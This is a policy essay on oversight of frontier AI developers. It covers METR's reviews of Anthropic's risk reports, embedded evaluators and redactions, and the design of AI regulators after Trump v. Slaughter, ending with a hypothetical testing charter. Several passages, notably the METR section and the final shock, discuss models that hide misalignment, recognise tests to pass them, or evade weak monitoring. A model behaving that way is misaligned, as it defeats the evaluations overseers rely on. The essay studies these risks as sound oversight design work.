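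A stock market listing could strengthen shareholder lawsuits as an outside check on Anthropic. Delaware lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, but only if they own at least 2% of its shares or, when the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake would cost $20 billion, so listing would let many more investors sue. Those suits would still be hard to win, since the law gives directors wide discretion in balancing those duties.

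### What METR saw and concluded

The Trust's directors also need reliable information about Anthropic's models, and outside reviewers could supply some of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has given METR different amounts of access each time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. In March 2026, METR reviewed another report using a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one (METR, 2026).

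An outside review can improve the document it examines. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not do such research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

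*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026, dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion during Anthropic's checks before publication.

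Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These judgements are compatible, because a risk can be low even when nobody has good evidence that a model is well behaved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, based partly on the company's own alignment tests. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Anthropic also lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

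A hypothetical example shows why passing a weak test provides little reassurance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned. A sound model passes the company's tests 95% of the time, and a misaligned model that recognises the tests passes 80% of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment falls only from 10% to about 9%. If misaligned models passed 5% of the time, it would fall to about 0.6%.

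METR's reassurance also holds only for a short time. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot do enough damage, it will rise as they become more capable, unless safeguards improve too.

According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the public version of Anthropic's report left out examples that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such examples may be justified on security grounds, since they could show someone how to avoid detection. But the omission also made the company look safer, so a careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic.

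### Wider access, with redactions

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto their findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can still require some redactions.

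METR published the first results of its wider access on 5 November. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and had updated the one for automated AI research since its previous risk report. It may have had good reasons, but an outside review is a weaker check if the company can change the threshold.

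METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and say whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than omitting the evidence without saying so, because readers know when they are relying on METR's judgement.

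### Whether a reviewer admitted by consent can be a real check

Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot tell them to leave. He also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to watch a company of thousands. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges adds that $10 million of its recent funding came from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

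An accountant with such ties might have to decline the job. The ties are a reason to want a second reviewer with different funding and friends, and Anthropic has named two others, SecureBio and Accenture. But METR's findings are evidence that these ties have not made it compliant. A reviewer trying to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to call the company's misalignment case far from adequate while the company could still veto the review.

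The more serious weakness is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, apparently UK AISI, which had no power to require it. Refusing a reviewer does at least send a public signal. Suppose one company in ten has a serious hidden problem, and that such companies expel their reviewers half the time while the others do so 5% of the time. An expulsion would then raise the probability of a serious problem from 10% to 53%. That could deter a company that needs the trust of investors and governments from expelling its reviewers.

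Companies can also limit a reviewer less conspicuously, by offering fewer documents or redacting more. Outsiders can look for this by comparing the terms of access from one review to the next. METR describes what it saw, which allows such a comparison. By its account, access was narrow for the review of 20 October and much wider for those of 5 November.

A reviewer without legal powers can still make it harder for directors to ignore a problem. Once METR has published a finding that Anthropic's monitoring is weak, the company's directors can hardly claim they weren't told. If they did nothing and a disaster followed, shareholders could cite the finding as a red flag under the Caremark doctrine. The risk of a lawsuit gives directors a reason to respond, although suing after a disaster would be a poor substitute for preventing it.

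Cotra raises a more basic objection that would apply even to a reviewer with full legal powers. There is no settled way to measure whether advanced AI systems might try to escape human control, so auditors do not yet have a clear standard to apply. Cotra thinks the evidence itself should be public, because researchers cannot develop such standards from judgements they cannot inspect. Redactions therefore hide the results of existing tests and also slow the development of better ones.

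The dispute has since reached the British Parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on AI research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrets were a reason to keep the report from the public but not from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

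## How AI safety bodies could be built to keep their capacity

A statute could settle disputes like Byrne's in advance by giving a public body the right to see a company's evidence, but designers of an AI safety body also have to protect its funding, staff and influence. The SEC had such rights when it examined Madoff and still missed his fraud, and England's Care Quality Commission kept its powers while it lost its specialists. Each measure below protects against a particular loss, and most have failed somewhere.

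### Industry fees and the price of deadlines

A body funded by a yearly vote of the legislature can lose its money in any year. Fees from industry reduce that risk. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies to review their new drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million, and fees pay for most of the agency's drug-review work. Reviews became much faster once the FDA could hire more reviewers. During the government shutdown of December 2018 and January 2019, the agency kept reviewing drugs with fees it had already collected, though it could not accept new applications that required a fee.

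In return for the fees, companies got deadlines for the FDA's reviews. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals had bunched in the weeks before these deadlines. The odds that a drug would later be withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The estimate was very uncertain because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and FDA staff disputed the data. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among last-minute approvals. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so finish near the deadline, but that doesn't explain why approvals started to bunch when the deadlines were introduced.

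The FDA's fees also have to be renewed every five years, and the agency negotiates its targets with the industry each time. An AI regulator would be in a weaker position because it would bargain with about five large companies instead of a whole industry. It would be safer to fix the fee in law, require companies to pay it regardless of the regulator's decisions, and keep review times out of the negotiations.

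Congress lets the FDA collect fees only if public spending on drug review stays above a set level. This stops Congress from quietly replacing public money with industry money, but it could make a deep cut worse. Suppose an AI safety body gets $40 million from taxpayers and $40 million in fees. If the legislature halves the taxpayer money, the body loses a quarter of its income. If that cut also ends the fees, the body loses three-quarters. Guaranteed funding from another source can also fail, as when the leaders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau argued that they could not lawfully request theirs.

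### What happens when the body stays silent

A default rule determines what happens to a product if the overseer does nothing. The rule matters most when the overseer has lost its staff, leaders or quorum, because the overseer is then least able to act.

American drug law has at different times allowed and barred the sale of a new drug when the regulator did not act. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. She kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. If the FDA had had no one to review the application, the drug could have gone on sale. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for the FDA's approval.

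If no response from a safety body counts as a refusal, a body that has lost its capacity blocks every application. Companies then have a strong reason to want it properly funded, but an equally strong reason to want quick approvals. US chemical regulation changed in a similar way. Until 2016, a manufacturer could start making a new chemical if the EPA did not act within 90 days. Congress then required the agency to decide on each one, and the industry has complained about delays since.

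An invented example shows how much depends on the way staff respond to that pressure. Suppose companies want to release 20 frontier models a year, two of which are dangerous. A fully staffed body checks all 20 and catches 80% of the dangerous ones, with no false alarms. Now suppose the body loses half its staff.

| Situation | Dangerous models released per year | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
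| Full staff | 0.4 | 0 |
| Half the staff, silence means approval | 1.2 | 0 |
| Half the staff, silence means refusal, careful reviews of ten models | 0.2 | 9 |
| Half the staff, silence means refusal, rushed reviews of all 20 that catch 50% | 1.0 | 0 |

When reviews are rushed, the strict default is barely better than the lax one. If the rushed reviews caught only 40% of dangerous models, the two defaults would be equally bad. A strict default therefore also needs a rule that staff cannot approve a model until they complete a minimum set of tests.

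The careful reviews also do harm, since they keep nine safe models off the market. A designer can reduce this harm by letting a company take an overdue case to a second public laboratory that applies the same tests. This is better than letting the model through, but the country must pay for two sets of experts.

### Specialist pay and staffing floors

Higher pay helps a safety body hire and keep staff who understand AI. It seems to have helped UK AISI recruit faster than the EU AI Office, though UK AISI also had other advantages. But high salaries cause resentment among other officials and are an easy target for politicians looking for savings.

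The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that would write the American testing centre into law, shows how tight funding is. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with up to $10 million in 2026. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year with overheads, $20 million would pay for 50 specialists and leave nothing for computers. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient", but he withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts". According to Transformer, House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million. The bill would only authorise the spending, so Congress would still have to vote for the money each year.

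A government can meet a staffing floor, a legal minimum number of employees, without preserving a safety body's capacity. The injunction that protected jobs at the consumer finance bureau worked somewhat like a floor, and at least one examiner stayed on the payroll for 17 months with no assignments. A government can also meet a floor by replacing veterans with novices. As AI tools take over more of the testing, a floor could make the body worse by forcing it to spend money on people when it needs computing power. A requirement to do a minimum amount of work, such as fully testing every frontier model, would be harder to meet with idle staff.

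### Dismissal after Trump v. Slaughter

Fixed terms are supposed to keep a government from removing an overseer who reports bad news. US law gave many commissioners further protection by letting the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, without alleging any of these grounds. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to challenge her dismissal.

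In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter, struck down FTC commissioners' protection from being removed at will, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, and that the FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. Its members must therefore answer to the president, which in the majority's view requires that he can remove them at will. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling unsettles more than a century of practice going back to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the regulator that Olney had advised the railroads to keep.

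The decision concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes it more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. On either reading, a new AI agency could not claim such a tradition.

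Legal protection from dismissal therefore offers almost no security to the head of an American AI regulator that can issue binding rules or block a release. It might still help at a body that only tests models and reports what it finds, since the Court left room for agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power". But a legal right to demand access to a company's models could count as executive power too. Congress may have to choose between a tester whose director is protected but which relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, and one that can demand access but whose director the president can dismiss at will. It could also place a tester in the legislative branch, as it did with the GAO, whose head serves a single 15-year term. That tester could investigate and publish its findings, but it could not give orders to companies.

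The Court did not decide whether a president may directly remove lower-ranking officers whom an agency head appoints, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may also affect civil servants' job protection. This uncertainty is a risk for specialists considering government jobs.

The practical loss is probably smaller than the legal one, because formal independence had only a modest effect on what happened in practice in Hanretty and Koop's European data. The American AI centre never had formal independence, and Collin Burns lasted only four days as its director.

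### Members who stay, and boards that stop

If members serve until they are replaced, a board won't empty just because a government or senate fails to appoint anyone. This rule would have helped the WTO's Appellate Body, which lost its members as their terms ended. It doesn't prevent vacancies caused by resignations or dismissals, and it gives a president who likes a member whose term has expired a reason never to nominate a successor, whom the Senate might question.

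Quorum rules are meant to stop one or two people from using a whole board's powers. The Congressional Research Service lists them among the ways Congress could still limit a president's control. Congress could also require a supermajority, so that at least one member from the minority party had to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that either rule could leave an agency slow or unable to act.

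After *Slaughter* these rules have a further weakness, because the president can create the vacancies. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes, and the president dismisses both minority members. The three remaining members, all allies of the president, can decide nothing if the rule counts all five seats, but everything if it counts only sitting members. A president who wants no regulation gains from a paralysed commission if the default rule treats inaction as approval, but would face angry companies if it treats inaction as refusal.

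The best arrangement may be to limit which actions need a quorum. Staff could keep testing and publishing without one, and existing restrictions could stay in force, while new approvals waited for a full board.

### When a government should be free to cut

These protections are justified only if an overseer should keep its capacity, and an elected government may reasonably disagree that it should. If a director with a fixed term and a guaranteed income blocks a medical AI model that would have saved lives, voters cannot remove the person responsible, as they could a president. The Supreme Court's majority wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president "with those with whom he cannot work". It also doubted that agencies insulated from the president are really independent, since they are often more subservient to Congress.

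Insulation protects bad regulators as well as good ones. The Civil Aeronautics Board, probably the closest American case to full capture, limited competition among airlines for decades before Congress abolished it. It would have been much harder to close if it had had protected fees, a minimum staffing level and members nobody could dismiss. An AI licensing body could also be captured if the largest developers came to value expensive tests that their smaller rivals could not afford. Its designers cannot know in advance whether it will turn out more like the Civil Aeronautics Board or the FDA.

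These are strong reasons against measures that stop a government from acting, such as protection from dismissal, guaranteed funding and staffing floors, but much weaker reasons against measures that make it act in the open. Congress was entitled to end federal noise control, but an expiry date in the law would have forced it to choose openly between repeal and funding. The date would also have given opponents a regular chance to end the programme by delaying its renewal, and the FDA's renewals every five years show that industry can use such a date to bargain.

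A strict default rule is hard to defend on democratic grounds. A legislature that halves the body's budget would also, in effect, ban some models without voting on them. A later majority would need a new law to lift the ban, and in the United States that law might need to survive a veto. The case for a strict default has to rest on the danger of frontier models, so it makes sense to apply it only to the few most capable ones.

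### Duties to publish and rights of access

A duty to publish makes a body harder to bypass, because outsiders can compare its findings with what the government does next. The American centre had no such duty, so an instruction in June was enough to stop its reports. A statute could require a summary of every evaluation within 30 days and allow officials to remove only genuine trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. It could also require officials to list what they removed, as METR did in its report on Anthropic, and to send the full version to a legislative committee.

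The exceptions are the duty's weak point, because almost anything about an unreleased model is commercially sensitive. A company that fears publication may also tell the testers less, and officials can comply with the letter of the duty by writing reports with no significant information. Outsiders must be able to enforce the duty in court, as the noise campaigners did, and a firm date in the statute would make that easier.

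A legal right of access prevents companies from choosing what an overseer sees. The EU AI Office used its power this autumn after finding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily were not enough. But access doesn't ensure that an overseer acts in time. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access to its confidential records and still moved too slowly. Evaluators who work permanently inside a company would see much more than visitors do, but they might come to think like its employees, as some bank regulators apparently did. Rotating them among companies would help, though they would lose some knowledge of each company's systems.

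### Several overseers

A second oversight body can catch what the first one misses, as a state regulator did in the GAO's 2007 licence test, or keep working after somebody has disabled the first. Overlapping oversight works badly when each body relies on the other, or when the law keeps them from sharing information, as it did with BaFin and Germany's accounting panel.

Suppose one oversight body catches 60% of serious problems. Two such bodies working independently would together catch 84%. But if each relaxes because the other exists, and its rate drops to 35%, together they would catch only about 58%, slightly less than the single body did. The two bodies should therefore work on the same cases separately for at least part of the time, and compare results afterwards.

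American banking has many overlapping regulators. Judge and Awrey argue in *The Administrative State, Financial Regulation, and the Case for Commissions* that this fragmentation slows the flow of information, leaves gaps and causes disputes over who is in charge. For AI in the United States, the simplest way to create overlap is to leave the states free to regulate, as the three most recent federal proposals all do.

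### Scheduled reviews and a yearly statement

Judge and Awrey propose that Congress commit in advance to convening a commission on the financial system every ten years. The commission would map how the system had changed, assess the effects of earlier reforms, look for new threats and recommend changes. They argue mainly that Congress seldom acts without a prompt and that reviews after a crisis are improvised. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank led to hearings and separate reports from at least five agencies, but no coordinated attempt to combine the lessons.

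Regular commissions have some historical support. The National Monetary Commission laid the groundwork for the Federal Reserve, though that commission followed a century of frequent financial crises. The commission on the 2008 crisis was not central to the reforms, and Judge and Awrey claim only that regular commissions would be "useful, if modest". A scheduled review can detect slow decay that no single event reveals. But a government can leave the reviewers' seats empty or, as Australia did, lengthen the interval between reviews.

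Ten years between reviews is far too long for AI, since the first government testing bodies are only three years old. Two years seems more sensible, with an extra review after any serious incident.

Between reviews, the body could publish a yearly statement of its own capacity. The most useful things to report would be how many frontier models it should have tested and how many it did, how experienced its technical staff are, how long its findings have gone unresolved, how often managers overruled staff, and when it last used each of its powers. This would cost little and leave an elected government free to make cuts. No direct evidence shows that such statements work, and a director has obvious reasons to write a flattering one. An outside auditor should therefore check a sample of the figures, and the statement should include results from tests with planted faults, which are harder to embellish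 than a staff count.

### The four American bills

Congress was considering four relevant proposals in early December 2026. They differ most in who does the testing and in what happens if the government does nothing.

| Bill | Stage | Who tests | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved unanimously by the House Science Committee on 25 June | The existing centre, under voluntary agreements | Companies can release the model |
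| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Independent verification organisations | Companies can apparently release it |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | The model stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Companies can apparently release it if it meets federal standards |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would impose the least on companies but do the most to preserve the existing centre. Transformer expects a legal mandate to make the centre harder to abolish and more attractive to recruits. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of its parent agency. But no company or official would have to act on the centre's findings, so they could bypass it even if it kept its staff.

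*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the other three bills would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act began as the oversight part of a much larger draft. Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July, seven weeks after that draft appeared (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support, and it contains no binding federal safety standards. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A regulator that looked only for risks on that scale would miss many of the smaller failures that could show whether its methods work.

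Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the four that would clearly block a release if the regulator didn't respond, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. That would protect the public if the regulator lost its staff, but the regulator would also face the kind of pressure to approve hastily that the FDA has faced.

Both the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private verifiers, so who picks and pays them is crucial. The White House seems to be moving towards a similar arrangement, since its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial, would remove much of the conflict of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the possibility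 that, with only about five frontier laboratories to examine, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. It also points out that a testing requirement is binding only to the extent that the American centre has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which might have let them see accidents like those of July. The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability is a useful backup because injured people can sue even when the regulator has no staff. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,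 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

The draft's weak point is that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would depend largely on today's small centre and voluntary access to recognise one.

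None of the three regulators would have much independence from the president, since each would sit inside a Cabinet department. After *Slaughter*, that is probably realistic, but it means a president's advisers could bypass the testers again, as they apparently did in June. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the Secretary to publish reasons for any decision that departs from the testers' findings.

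### A short charter and four shocks

These measures could be combined in the charter of a hypothetical AI testing body that has $80 million a year, half of it from fees, and about 20 frontier models to test.

1. Developers must give the body full access to a frontier model, including its internal parameters, before they use it widely themselves or release it.
2. Nobody may release the model until the body publishes an approval. After 60 days without a decision, the developer may take the case to a second public laboratory.
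3. Neither laboratory may approve a model until its staff have completed a published list of tests.
4. Developers owe their fees whatever the body decides.
5. Three scientists sign each finding, and the director can overrule them only in writing. A career deputy, named in advance, takes over if the director leaves.
6. Each decision comes with a public summary. The legislature and the national auditor receive the full report.
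7. "Unable to evaluate" is a permitted finding, and it has the same effect as a refusal.
8. Outsiders plant flaws in ten models each year. The body publishes the results in its capacity statement, and an outside team reviews it every two years.

Suppose the legislature halves the budget to $40 million by cutting both its own share and the fees. If security, offices and reporting still cost $16 million, the money for tests falls from $64 million to $24 million, which pays for seven full tests instead of 20. The other 13 models have to wait or go to the second laboratory. The charter prevents the body from hiding the cut by running 20 superficial tests, and companies start complaining within months. The legislature can then restore the money or hold a public vote to weaken clause 2 or 3. A charter can't prevent such a vote, and shouldn't do so in a democracy.

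A president who dislikes a finding might dismiss the director, and in the United States the charter could not prevent this after *Slaughter*. The deputy then takes over, and earlier refusals stay in force. A compliant successor could still overrule the scientists, but each time the legislature would receive the scientists' finding and the successor's written reasons. This fails if the successor can also transfer or dismiss the scientists, because those who remain may then sign whatever the successor wants.

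Approvals take effect only when the body publishes them, so a government that banned publication would also stop new models from reaching the market. Companies that might ignore a dispute about transparency would then have a strong reason to fight the ban. But a hostile government could use the same clause to hurt one company by holding back its approval. The company could turn to the second laboratory unless the ban covered both, in which case it would have to go to court.

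The last shock is a model that the staff cannot evaluate, perhaps because it recognises their tests. If they know they cannot evaluate it, clause 7 lets them say so without approving the model, and the developer has to find better evidence. If they don't know, the planted flaws can help reveal the problem, provided the charter suspends approvals whenever the body finds fewer than eight of the ten. A body that catches 90% of such flaws would pass about 93% of the time, and one that catches half would pass about 5% of the time. But outsiders can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know how to make, so a body could pass every year and still miss a new kind of deception.
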